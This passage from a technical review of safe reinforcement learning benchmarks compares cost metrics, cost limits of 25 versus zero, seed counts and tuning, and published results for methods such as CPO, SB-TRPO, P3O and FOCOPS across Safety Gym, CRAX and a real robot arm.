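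Suppose one policy has a cost of 25 in every episode, while another has no cost in nine episodes out of ten and a cost of 250 in the tenth. Both average 25 per episode, so both meet the limit.

| Measure | Steady policy | Erratic policy |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost | 25 | 25 |
| Share of cost-free episodes | 0% | 90% |
| Share of episodes costing more than 25 | 0% | 10% |
| Average cost of the worst half | 25 | 50 |
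| Average cost of the worst tenth | 25 | 250 |

The erratic policy has a larger share of cost-free episodes, but the steady policy scores better on the tail measures in the last two rows. The erratic policy is far better if any contact ruins the robot, while the steady one is far better if the robot can absorb minor damage but would be destroyed by 250 steps of it.

In published results, too, which agent looks safer can depend on the measure. The CPO agents with an average cost of 42.6 averaged 85.2 over the worst half of their test episodes. That is twice the overall average, so the other half must have had zero cost. SAC-Lag, a Lagrangian version of SAC, had a higher average cost of 57.1 but a slightly lower average of 83.0 over its worst half. Neither method met the cost limit of 25.

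Wagner and colleagues report the share of cost-free episodes, which they call the safety probability. Their method, SB-TRPO, requires each update to achieve a fixed fraction of the largest possible cost reduction and raises reward within that constraint. On the harder Goal task with the Point robot, the average cost was 18 for SB-TRPO and 17 for TRPO-Lagrangian, so both would meet a limit of 25. But 32% of SB-TRPO's episodes had some cost, compared with 21% of TRPO-Lagrangian's, so the average cost of an unsafe episode was about 56 for SB-TRPO and about 81 for TRPO-Lagrangian.

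When the Car robot had to push a box, P3O incurred no cost in 76% of episodes, compared with 71% for SB-TRPO, but its average cost was twice as high (28 against 14). P3O would therefore fail a strict limit of 25 on average cost, despite having more cost-free episodes.

Wagner and colleagues also report a "safe reward", which is the average return when every unsafe episode counts as zero. If the steady and erratic policies both earn 20 per episode, their safe rewards are 0 and 18. The measure works badly when returns are negative, because an agent that earns −2 in a safe episode would have scored 0 if it had hit something. CPO's average return on the harder Goal task was −1.5, but its safe reward was higher, at −1.3.

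### Expected maximum consecutive cost steps

None of these measures distinguishes 25 separate unsafe steps from one unsafe stretch of 25 steps. Eckel and colleagues proposed a measure for this, the expected maximum consecutive cost steps (EMCC), and apply it to the training period:

1. In each episode, find the longest unbroken run of steps with a cost, and divide it by the length of the episode.
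2. Take the highest of these values in each batch of episodes that the agent collects between updates.
3. Average the results over all batches in one third of training. In the version they use for their experiments, average only the highest tenth.

In a 1,000-step episode, the value is 0.025 if the steady policy incurs its cost of 25 in a single stretch and 0.001 if its unsafe steps are all isolated.

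Eckel and colleagues argue that a long violation does more harm than a few brief ones, and that brief violations are more useful for learning because they show the agent where the unsafe region begins. The claim about harm is plausible for a motor that overheats, but less so for fragile objects such as vases, where many brief contacts can do more damage than one long one.

The experiments compared five methods, with three seeds each, on three tasks from Safety-Gymnasium and four levels of a new task, Circle2D. In Circle2D, the agent earns more reward the closer it gets to the centre of a forbidden circle, and the best safe position is at the end of a corridor cut into the far side. Episodes last at most 50 steps, and the cost limit is 5.

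On the hardest level of Circle2D, CPO had the same cost rate, 0.11, as WCSAC, a version of SAC that limits the average cost of the worst half of episodes. But in the last third of training, EMCC was 0.20 for CPO and 0.50 for WCSAC, which corresponds to unsafe stretches of about 10 and 25 steps. The ranking was reversed for the final policies, with an average cost of 8.3 for CPO and almost zero for WCSAC.

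A low EMCC does not mean that a method is safe. TRPO-Lagrangian had the lowest values late in training on three levels of Circle2D because it had learned to take the shortest path, straight through the forbidden circle. On two of those levels, it took 9 unsafe steps per episode, nearly twice the limit, but 9 steps out of 50 give an EMCC of only 0.18. On the Circle task in Safety-Gymnasium, SAC-Lag had the lowest EMCC for the last two thirds of training and a final cost of 182, more than seven times the limit. Eckel and colleagues recommend reading EMCC together with the cost curve, which would show the violations in both cases.

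Batch size also distorts comparisons. The on-policy methods, TRPO-Lagrangian and CPO, collected 10 or 20 episodes per batch, while the off-policy methods collected one. Suppose that one episode in 100 contains an unsafe stretch lasting a quarter of the episode and the rest have no cost. With one episode per batch, the highest tenth of batches averages 0.025. With 10 episodes per batch, nearly a tenth of all batches contain a bad episode, and the average is 0.24. The same behaviour looks almost ten times worse in an on-policy method. CPO scored better than WCSAC despite its larger batches, so this distortion does not undermine that comparison.

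Dividing by episode length helps when episodes can end early. A simulated runner that falls after 20 steps, with 17 of them in a row above the speed limit, has a cost of only 17 but a value of 0.85 on this measure. In the first third of training on the Hopper velocity task, TRPO-Lagrangian had a lower cost per episode than SAC-LB, another version of SAC, partly because TRPO-Lagrangian's episodes were shorter. Its EMCC was higher, at 0.85 compared with 0.76, although larger batches could account for a gap of that size.

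### Should the limit be 25 or zero?

Ray and colleagues let Safety Gym's users choose the limit and did not argue for the limit of 25 that they used themselves. Later researchers kept 25, which makes results easier to compare. SafeOR-Gym uses it even for its chemical plant and power grid tasks.

Wagner and colleagues argue that no number of catastrophic failures is acceptable. They accept a positive cost limit for wear or battery use, but say that in safety-critical tasks such a limit makes the safety requirement one more setting to tune. With a limit of zero, the usual constraint on average cost becomes an almost-sure constraint. Costs cannot be negative, so their average is zero only if the probability of any cost is zero.

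Ma, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Joint Synthesis of Safety Certificate and Safe Control Policy*, had already set the limit to zero for TRPO-Lagrangian, PPO-Lagrangian and CPO on Safety Gym tasks. None of the three learned a policy without violations on any task. The paper's own method did, by constraining every step so that the robot moves away from danger before it is too late to stop.

A limit of zero makes methods hard to rank when all of them exceed it. On the harder tasks in Wagner and colleagues' comparison, every method had unsafe episodes, so all of them would have failed under Ray and colleagues' rule. Researchers who set the limit to zero therefore need a graded measure, such as the share of cost-free episodes, to tell the methods apart.

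A cost limit of zero also puts Lagrangian methods at a disadvantage, since their multiplier can then never fall. Wagner and colleagues partly addressed this by giving the methods they compared with SB-TRPO a limit of 15. These methods became much less safe on the easier tasks with little gain in reward, and clearly less safe on the harder ones with a modest gain. The zero limit therefore does not seem to have reduced their reward much. A comparison at 25 would have suited SB-TRPO poorly, however, because it always pushes cost lower and cannot target a chosen positive limit.

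Safety Gym's hazards have no physical effect, so neither a limit of 25 nor a limit of zero is more correct for them. A limit of 25 suits a hazard that represents a muddy patch, and zero suits one that represents a pit.

### How rankings depend on the limit

Tomilin and colleagues varied the limit in CRAX only for PPOLag, so their test cannot show whether rankings change. Evidence from other tasks is mixed.

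*OmniPiano* (2026) trained simulated hands to play the piano under four limits on the power used by their motors, ranging from 4.32 to 144. CPO played more accurately under the two looser limits than under the two stricter ones, while CUP, a related method, played least accurately under the loosest limit. These results suggest that loosening the limit does not help all methods equally, but three seeds are too few to be sure.

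In *Interaction-Limited Safe Continuous-Time RL for Dynamical Medical Treatment* (2026), one version of CPO achieved near-perfect safety at some limits and did worse at others. The paper recommends choosing the limit together with the algorithm. That may be sensible for tuning, but Wagner and colleagues criticize this practice. A hospital cannot change its safety requirement to suit the software.

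*Constraint-Adaptive Policy Switching for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concerns agents that learn from a fixed set of recorded data. Its method, CAPS, produced safe results in 18, 31 and 33 cases under three cost settings, compared with 11, 19 and 22 for CDT, an earlier method. CAPS ranked above CDT in every setting, even though the number of safe results nearly doubled from the first setting to the third.

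A single limit can also be too strict or too loose for some tasks in a suite. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) set a limit of 20 on six Safety-Gymnasium tasks. On Push and Button, the returns of all four methods fell to nearly zero, and the paper concludes that the methods cannot be distinguished at such a limit. In CRAX, a limit of 25 is so loose on the easiest Humanoid Height and Walker Pathway tasks that even PPO meets it. Setting a separate limit for each task would solve both problems, but it would also give researchers more freedom to pick limits that favor their own method.

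Researchers who work with recorded data usually test each method at several cost limits and divide its cost by the limit, so that a value of 1 or less always means the method met the limit. *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) follows this practice. Some methods use one policy for all the limits, while others need a new training run for each.

With a strict cost cutoff, small differences in cost can decide the ranking even when the limit stays the same. On the easiest Point Goal task in CRAX, FOCOPS earned a reward of 37.2 at a cost of 25.1, and PPOLag earned 34.3 at a cost of 24.9. PPOLag wins because it took one fewer unsafe step in every five episodes. At level 3 of Reacher Reach, CRPO lost to FOCOPS despite a higher reward and a cost that rounds to 25.0.

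Tomilin and colleagues count how often each method earned the highest reward among methods with a cost below 25, over 24 combinations of task and level. With the same policies and a threshold of 26, CRPO would rise from three wins to five and FOCOPS would drop from six to five. Win counts also don't show the margin of victory. On the hardest version of Spider Lift, P3O won with a reward of 0.1 because every other method below the cost threshold scored 0.0.

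### Seeds and tuning

Two training runs of the same method can end very differently, so a difference between two averages may be due to chance. Ray and colleagues used three seeds per task in 2019. To measure the uncertainty in average scores, Tomilin and colleagues trained eight methods with 20 seeds each on all eight of CRAX's easiest tasks. They calculated the 95% confidence interval for each final score and expressed half its width as a percentage of the average score.

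| Seeds | Half-width of the interval, averaged over tasks |
|---|---|
| 2 | about 90% |
| 3 | 40% |
| 5 | 22% |

With three seeds, scores of 30 and 34 would typically have intervals of about 18 to 42 and 20 to 48, which overlap so much that they give almost no evidence about which method is better. Adding seeds narrows the interval quickly at first and more slowly after about five. If scores are roughly normal with standard deviation s, the half-width is about 2.5s for three seeds, 1.2s for five and 0.7s for ten.

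Tomilin and colleagues used 10 seeds in their main comparison, which reduced the half-width to about 5% on Point Goal and Point Circle but left it at about 30% on Point Push, Spider Lift and Walker Pathway. On the hardest tasks, it was still about 30% with 20 seeds because an agent occasionally fails to learn anything useful.

A narrow interval from a few seeds can be misleading. On Reacher Reach and Point Push, the first three runs happened to agree, so the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20.

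Running more seeds does not correct for unequal tuning. On the easiest Point Push task, FOCOPS earned a reward of 64.3 in the main CRAX comparison and PPOLag earned 26.6. In a separate test with three seeds, lowering PPOLag's clip, which limits how much each update can change the policy, from 0.3 to 0.1 raised its reward from 25 to 81, with a cost of 24.9. FOCOPS does not use this setting, and its best reward in any of the tuning tests was 71. The ranking of the two methods on this task therefore depends on a setting unrelated to safety.

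Tuning a method on the same tasks used to report its results adds another bias. If a researcher tries five equally good settings and reports the best result, chance alone will raise it above the true average by about 1.2 standard deviations of a single result. The bias is larger for methods with more settings to try. A researcher can still pick settings that scored well by chance in Safety Gym, even though its random layouts keep an agent from memorising a map.

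Ray and colleagues tuned each class of algorithm by hand and warned that their results do not show each algorithm's best performance. Tomilin and colleagues kept the default settings for their main comparison, so they did not pick lucky results, but those defaults came from software tuned for robots without cost limits. To avoid both problems, researchers could give every method the same number of tuning runs on one set of tasks and report results on another. Faster simulators make this more practical. The full CRAX evaluation took two weeks on one graphics processor, and Tomilin and colleagues estimate that the equivalent in Safety-Gymnasium would take almost a year.

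## What the comparisons have found

### The 2019 baselines

Ray and colleagues published the first large comparison on Safety Gym along with the suite. They trained five methods on all 18 tasks with costs, using three seeds per task. PPO and TRPO ignore cost, and the other three are designed to keep it within the limit. The scores are relative to PPO's, and a violation of 0 means the method met the limit.

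| Method | Return | Violation | Cost rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| TRPO | 1.094 | 1.132 | 1.004 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.245 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 |

On a task where PPO's cost is 60 and the limit is 25, these averages would correspond to a cost of about 46 for CPO and about 26 for PPO-Lagrangian. Both Lagrangian methods met the limit to within chance variation, so CPO ranks below them, although its return was more than twice as high. TRPO-Lagrangian had a higher return than PPO-Lagrangian but also a higher cost rate, so neither ranks above the other.

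This reversed the ranking in the original CPO paper, probably because CPO's approximations are less accurate on Safety Gym's harder tasks.

On average in the 2019 comparison, the Lagrangian methods gave up two thirds to three quarters of PPO's return. The loss can be much smaller on an easy task. On the easier Goal task with the Point robot, Liu and colleagues' SAC agents earned a return of 25.6 within the limit, and Ji and colleagues' agent, which ignored the limit, earned 26.3. The 2019 average also covers crowded floors and a four-legged robot.

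### Ten methods with a limit of zero

Wagner and colleagues set the limit to zero for ten existing methods and compared them with their own, SB-TRPO. They designed SB-TRPO because CPO, with a limit of zero, spends much of its training on recovery steps, which ignore reward.

Their example of the fault is a robot that first decides whether to enter a room and then, if it enters, chooses between an action that safely earns a reward and one that may cause an accident. The best policy always enters and always takes the safe action. CPO lowers the expected cost both by taking the risky action less often and by entering less often. Wagner and colleagues prove that its updates never raise the probability of entering, so if the first policy enters 30% of the time, no later one enters more often.

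SB-TRPO calculates the step that raises reward most and the step that lowers cost most, then blends them. It uses just enough of the cost step to get 75% of the largest possible cost reduction. For example, suppose the reward step would raise the cost by 1 and the cost step would lower it by 4. The blend must lower the cost by 75% of 4, which is 3, so it is 80% cost step and 20% reward step (0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 1 = 3).

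An idealised version of this update converges to the lowest possible cost, and to the highest reward available at that cost, in any task with finitely many states and actions. The practical version's guarantee is weaker and holds only for sufficiently small steps with exact gradients.

The experiments used five navigation tasks at level 2 and two speed-limit tasks, with 20 million training steps and five seeds. The table gives the percentage of navigation episodes without any cost. The last column gives the number of tasks with a positive average return. On Goal and Push, a negative return means that the robot, or the box it had to push, tended to move away from its target.

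| Method | Car Circle | Point Push | Car Push | Point Goal | Car Goal | Tasks with positive return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB-TRPO | 99 | 79 | 71 | 68 | 66 | 5 |
| P3O | 94 | 78 | 76 | 64 | 52 | 5 |
| CUP | 75 | 67 | 47 | 15 | 15 | 4 |
| FOCOPS | 96 | 66 | 72 | 34 | 27 | 4 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 86 | 59 | 65 | 47 | 45 | 3 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 81 | 78 | 89 | 79 | 75 | 3 |
| RCPO | 90 | 84 | 81 | 85 | 77 | 2 |
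| CPO | 99 | 77 | 93 | 86 | 82 | 1 |
| C-TRPO | 97 | 83 | 88 | 88 | 89 | 1 |
| PCPO | 89 | 79 | 82 | 81 | 77 | 1 |
| CPPO-PID | 91 | 79 | 72 | 81 | 69 | 1 |

Most methods with many cost-free episodes completed little of the task. In videos of Car Goal, the CPO and C-TRPO robots stayed away from the area where the goals and obstacles were. CUP and FOCOPS earned the highest returns on the two Goal tasks but usually hit something.

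SB-TRPO and P3O were the only methods with a positive return on all five tasks. SB-TRPO was clearly better on Point Goal, with a return of 2.4 and a cost of 18, compared with 0.05 and 36 for P3O. On the speed-limit task with a swimming robot, P3O had more than twice SB-TRPO's return (110 against 49) and a lower average cost, but fewer cost-free episodes (88% against 98%).

On Point Goal, SB-TRPO earned only about 9% of the return of Ji and colleagues' agent, which ignored cost and earned 26.4. SB-TRPO still incurred some cost in nearly a third of its episodes. None of the eleven methods comes close to solving this task without cost.

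The zero limit causes much of the excessive caution of CPO and C-TRPO. Wagner and colleagues reran four methods with a limit of 15 and reported modest gains in reward at best, but these two methods gained much more. The table gives the safe reward, which counts every unsafe episode as zero, with the percentage of cost-free episodes in brackets.

| Method and limit | Car Circle | Point Push | Point Goal |
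|---|---|---|---|
| CPO, limit 0 | 0.96 (99%) | −1.2 (77%) | −1.3 (86%) |
| CPO, limit 15 | 8.3 (54%) | 0.24 (61%) | 0.29 (69%) |
| C-TRPO, limit 0 | 0.54 (97%) | −1.4 (83%) | −2.2 (88%) |
| C-TRPO, limit 15 | 11 (69%) | 0.48 (58%) | 1.2 (66%) |
| SB-TRPO | 7.5 (99%) | 0.33 (79%) | 1.6 (68%) |

With a limit of 15, C-TRPO nearly matches SB-TRPO on Point Goal, so a method designed for an allowance can sometimes learn a reasonable policy for a zero-cost task if it is trained with a small allowance. But the right allowance varies by task. On the swimming task, all four methods were given an allowance, and at most 1% of their episodes were free of cost.

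SB-TRPO also benefited from some tuning. Wagner and colleagues chose its 75% setting after a small search, while the other methods kept the default settings of a public code library. This difference is less of a concern because their results suggest that the setting mainly trades reward for safety. Using learned critics to estimate future reward and cost had a similar effect. With the setting still at 75%, the critics raised SB-TRPO's safe reward on Point Goal from 1.6 to 5.0 and lowered its share of cost-free episodes from 68% to 51%.

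### Opposite results for CPO

Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning in a Safety-Embedded MDP with Trajectory Optimization*, also tested CPO and TRPO-Lagrangian on the level 2 Push tasks with a limit of zero. They used the original Safety Gym, while Wagner and colleagues used Safety-Gymnasium. Each entry gives the average return, with the average cost in brackets.

| Task and method | Yang and colleagues | Wagner and colleagues |
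|---|---|---|
| Point Push, CPO | 2.05 (32.6) | −1.6 (5.8) |
| Car Push, CPO | 2.92 (52.4) | −1.4 (4.2) |
| Point Push, TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.18 (4.2) | −0.65 (9.3) |
| Car Push, TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.18 (3.3) | −0.21 (6.3) |

TRPO-Lagrangian achieved almost nothing in either study. In the first study, CPO pushed the box fairly well but hit many obstacles. In the second, it neither pushed the box well nor hit many obstacles. The two studies used different code for CPO, and the robots in the two suites move slightly differently. Yang and colleagues also tested each policy by always taking its average action, while Wagner and colleagues averaged over training episodes, in which the agent chooses partly at random. It is unclear from these results which difference matters most. CPO's behavior at a limit of zero therefore depends on details that the names of the method and the task don't specify.

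### The tasks in CRAX

CRAX is the largest of these comparisons. Tomilin and colleagues ran seven safe methods and ordinary PPO on eight tasks at three levels of difficulty, with 500 million training steps and ten seeds for each combination. The limit was 25 in every run.

| Task | Robot | What the robot must do | What changes from level 1 to 2 to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Point | reach goals among hazards | 12 passable hazards; 8 passable and 8 solid; 12 passable and 8 solid |
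| Circle | Point | circle at a set radius inside a boundary | the boundary tightens, with 0, 1 or 2 hazards |
| Push | Point | push a block to a goal | the goal stands still, then moves, then moves faster |
| Reach | two-jointed arm | reach a target without crossing hazards | 4, 7 or 10 hazards |
| Pathway | two-legged walker | walk without stepping on hazards | the largest gap between hazards shrinks from 6 m to 4 m to 2 m |
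| Height | humanoid | move forward under a low ceiling | the height limit falls from 1.30 m to 1.15 m to 1.00 m |
| Lift | six-legged spider | walk with some feet off the floor | 2, 3 or 4 feet |
| Velocity | humanoid | run below a speed limit | the limit falls from 1.41 to 1.06 to 0.71 m/s |

The first three tasks and Velocity are based on Safety-Gymnasium tasks, but most are harder than the originals. In Goal, the cost of a round hazard also rises from zero at the edge to a maximum at the centre, whereas the older suites assign a cost of 1 to every step inside.

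On the easiest Goal task, a safe agent can reach almost as many goals as an unsafe one. In one recorded episode, an agent trained with PPO drove straight through hazards and reached 33 goals. An agent trained with CRPO went around most of the hazards and reached 31.

### Which methods won

In the table, a method is safe on a task if its average cost is below 25, and the safe method with the highest reward wins. Each level has eight tasks. PPOCost subtracts the cost from the reward with a fixed weight of 1, and PPOSauté is a version of Sauté RL.

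| Method | Wins at levels 1, 2 and 3 | Total wins | Safe tasks at levels 1, 2 and 3 | Total safe, out of 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P3O | 2, 3, 3 | 8 | 5, 6, 6 | 17 |
| FOCOPS | 1, 2, 3 | 6 | 6, 7, 7 | 20 |
| CRPO | 1, 2, 0 | 3 | 6, 5, 3 | 14 |
| PPOLag | 2, 0, 0 | 2 | 7, 8, 8 | 23 |
| PPO | 1, 1, 0 | 2 | 2, 1, 0 | 3 |
| PPOPID | 0, 0, 1 | 1 | 8, 4, 7 | 19 |
| PPOCost | 0, 0, 1 | 1 | 7, 3, 2 | 12 |
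| PPOSauté | 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 3, 2, 1 | 6 |

Tomilin and colleagues call P3O and FOCOPS the strongest methods and find PPOLag the safest but too cautious to earn high rewards. On Goal, PPOLag's reward fell from 34.3 at level 1 to 16.7 at level 2 and 7.0 at level 3. Its cost at level 2 was only 7.3, so it could have taken far more risk without exceeding the limit.

The counts of safe tasks exaggerate some differences. PPOPID was unsafe on half the level 2 tasks, but its costs on those tasks were 25.2, 25.3, 26.1 and 26.5. The five methods that adjust to the measured cost during training (PPOLag, PPOPID, P3O, FOCOPS and CRPO) averaged a cost of at most 36.3 on every task at every level, while PPOCost reached 418 and PPOSauté 480.5.

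PPOCost's results illustrate the problem with fixed penalties. With the same penalty weight, its cost on Goal was needlessly low at level 1 (10.2), but rose to 50.2 at level 2 and 87.5 at level 3. A designer who tuned the weight on an easy floor would get an unsafe robot on a crowded one.

PPOSauté's high costs may come from Sauté RL's discount factor, which CRAX set to 0.99. At that value, a steady cost of 0.25 per step never uses up an allowance of 25, so an agent could incur a cost of 250 in a 1,000-step episode. All 24 of PPOSauté's average costs were below 0.25 times the episode length, which fits this explanation. When Tomilin and colleagues raised the factor to 0.999 on level 1 of Goal, the cost dropped from 93.6 to 0.2, but the reward also dropped, from 34.6 to −0.6.

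Counting safe tasks can also favour methods that do little. FOCOPS was safe on Lift, Pathway and Velocity at every level but hardly moved. At level 1 of Lift it earned 0.4, compared with 16.6 for P3O, and at level 3 no safe method earned more than 0.1. FOCOPS did much better on Goal, Push and Reach, so its six wins are weak evidence of how it would do with a walking robot.

On some tasks, the methods differed more in how well they learned the task than in how they handled the limit. A perfect learner that ignored the limit would earn at least as much reward as any safe agent. But PPO, which ignores the limit, earned only 30.0 at level 2 of Goal, while FOCOPS earned 73.3 within the limit. This level has solid obstacles, so a careful robot may do better because it loses less time. That can't fully explain the gap, since PPOSauté earned 61.3 while incurring more cost than PPO.

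### Camera images and simulation speed

The results above come from agents that observe lists of numbers, such as joint positions and lidar readings. Tomilin and colleagues also trained PPO, PPOLag, P3O and FOCOPS on 64 × 64-pixel images from a camera either on the robot or outside it. On five of the eight tasks, no method learned anything useful from images, even at level 1.

On the other three tasks, Goal, Push and Circle, every method earned less reward with the robot's own camera than with the usual numerical observations, and even less with the outside camera. With the outside camera, no agent learned to push the block. The constrained methods also had more trouble staying within the limit.

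PPO failed on the same five tasks without any limit, so those failures come from the difficulty of learning to see and move, and they aren't evidence about how well the algorithms handle constraints. The agents in HASARD also learned from images, and PPOPID stayed close to the limit there, but playing Doom with coarse graphics and button presses is a different problem from controlling a humanoid's joints.

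CRAX's other main contribution is speed, which comes from simulating on a graphics processor instead of a CPU. On the same machine, CRAX peaked at about 340,000 steps per second on Humanoid Velocity and about a million on Point Goal and Ant Velocity. Safety-Gymnasium peaked at 3,000 to 20,000, so CRAX was 25 to 180 times faster. Safety-Gymnasium was faster when only a few copies of a task ran at once, but it ran out of memory beyond 256 copies.

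To check whether CRAX's faster simulator changes the results, Tomilin and colleagues trained a Lagrangian version of PPO on Ant Velocity in both CRAX and Safety-Gymnasium, with ten seeds and 2 million steps. Rewards approached 3,000 and costs hovered around 25 in both suites. Agents in CRAX reached their final level of reward after about 1 million steps, compared with 1.9 million in Safety-Gymnasium, and exceeded the cost limit by less on the way. The results agree well given that the two versions differed in their contact physics and PPO code. The comparison covers only one task, which has no obstacles. CRAX's obstacle tasks differ too much from the originals for such a test.

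### Results that repeat across suites

The most consistent finding is that on-policy Lagrangian methods can hold a robot's average cost close to a positive limit. They did so in the 2019 comparison, in HASARD and in CRAX. When Tomilin and colleagues varied the settings of PPOLag, PPOPID and FOCOPS one at a time, the cost on Goal and Push also stayed within about 1.5 of the limit in all but one case.

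This does not hold for every task or algorithm. In SafeOR-Gym, TRPOLag met the limit in only five of eight cases. In Liu and colleagues' tests, the off-policy method SAC-Lagrangian met it on four of eight tasks.

Methods also repeatedly have difficulty with a limit of zero. Zhao and colleagues reported this in GUARD, and the agents in HASARD's hard mode mostly stopped attempting the task. Yang and colleagues and Wagner and colleagues found the same two failures, inactivity and collisions, with different code. The methods tested mostly learn by trial and error without a model of the obstacles, so the finding does not apply to shields or to filters that have an accurate simulator.

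The ranking of algorithms by reward differs between suites. PPOPID did best overall in HASARD but won only one of the 24 combinations in CRAX. Some of these differences come from settings unrelated to safety. On the easiest Push task in CRAX, lowering PPO's clip raised the rewards of PPOLag, PPOPID and P3O above that of FOCOPS. On Reach, stronger encouragement to act randomly during training raised PPOLag's reward from 38 to 117, slightly above FOCOPS's 113.

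Other changes come from settings that control safety directly. FOCOPS kept its cost at about 25 on all three levels of Goal in CRAX, but its cost was 88 on Point Goal in Wagner and colleagues' tests. The two studies used different cost limits and different multiplier settings. CRAX lets FOCOPS's multiplier rise to 100, while Wagner and colleagues list a value of 2, which is probably the maximum. If so, FOCOPS could not weight cost heavily enough to bring it near zero, and the cap partly explains its poor result. CUP had the same listed value and a cost of 110.

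CPO is the hardest method to summarise because it has repeatedly exceeded the cost limit on obstacle tasks, but by different amounts. Its cost was well above the limit in the 2019 comparison and in Eckel and colleagues' tests with a limit of 25. With a limit of zero, its cost was far above the limit in one study and slightly above it in another.

### Harder levels and noisy positions

An agent may be able to use what it learned on one version of a task in another. Tomilin and colleagues tested two ways of doing this at level 3 of CRAX. In the first, agents spent a third of their training on each level in turn. In the second, agents trained with PPO and no safety limit for half the steps, then switched to a safe method.

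Starting on easier levels helped on Pathway and Height but not on Goal. On Reach, it helped every method except PPOPID. Easier levels had also helped HASARD's agents on the tasks tested. Starting from an unsafe PPO agent helped only on Pathway, where ordinary training had made agents too cautious. On Reach, it left every method except FOCOPS above the limit, which suggests that unsafe behavior can be hard to unlearn.

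These agents kept learning on the new level, so the experiments measure whether earlier training saves time. They do not test how a finished policy performs on a floor more crowded than any it was trained on.

Yang and colleagues provide some evidence on a different kind of mismatch, errors in the perceived positions of obstacles. In their method, a learned policy only chooses a nearby point for the robot to head for. A planner then calculates a path to that point that keeps a set distance from every obstacle, and a third component steers the robot along it. When the planner received the true obstacle positions instead of its usual noisy ones, the return on the easier Push task rose from 4.3 to 10.0 with a simple robot called Mass, but barely changed with another called Point. The safety cost was zero either way. The noise made Mass less effective, but the safety margin apparently kept the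 robots safe.

In simulation, the method moved the box to the goal in 57% of episodes on Point Push and 58% on Car Push at level 2, with average costs of 0 and 0.25. TRPO-Lagrangian succeeded in 2% and 0% of episodes, respectively. The comparison is unequal because the planner is given the identity and rough location of the obstacles, and it treats them as stationary. It also needs more computing time, averaging 0.083 seconds per decision compared with 0.00017 for the other methods.

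### A test on a real robot

Yang and colleagues then moved their policy to a real Franka robot arm. The arm had 60 time steps to push a box to a goal by sliding its fingertip across a flat surface, while avoiding marked hazards and trying not to get stuck at a pillar. They tested their method and TRPO-Lagrangian, which they judged the best of the other methods in simulation, on the same ten layouts.

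| Method | Successes | Average reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues' method | 8 of 10 | 1.33 | 0 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0 of 10 | 0.22 | 0 |

The difference in success is too large to be luck, since a split this uneven would occur less than once in 1,000 such experiments if the two methods were equally good. The result also matches the simulation, where TRPO-Lagrangian rarely moved the box to the goal. On the real arm, it moved towards the box but never got it to the goal. The other method failed twice, because it ran out of time or got stuck near obstacles.

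The evidence about safety is weaker. Ten episodes without cost are too few to establish a low accident rate, because a policy that entered a hazard in one of every four episodes would still have about a 6% chance of avoiding hazards in all ten. TRPO-Lagrangian's zero cost is even less informative, because its robot never got the box to the goal and may have spent little time near the hazards. Yang and colleagues warn that errors in perception or in the model of the robot make safety hard to guarantee in practice, even when the planner produces safe paths.
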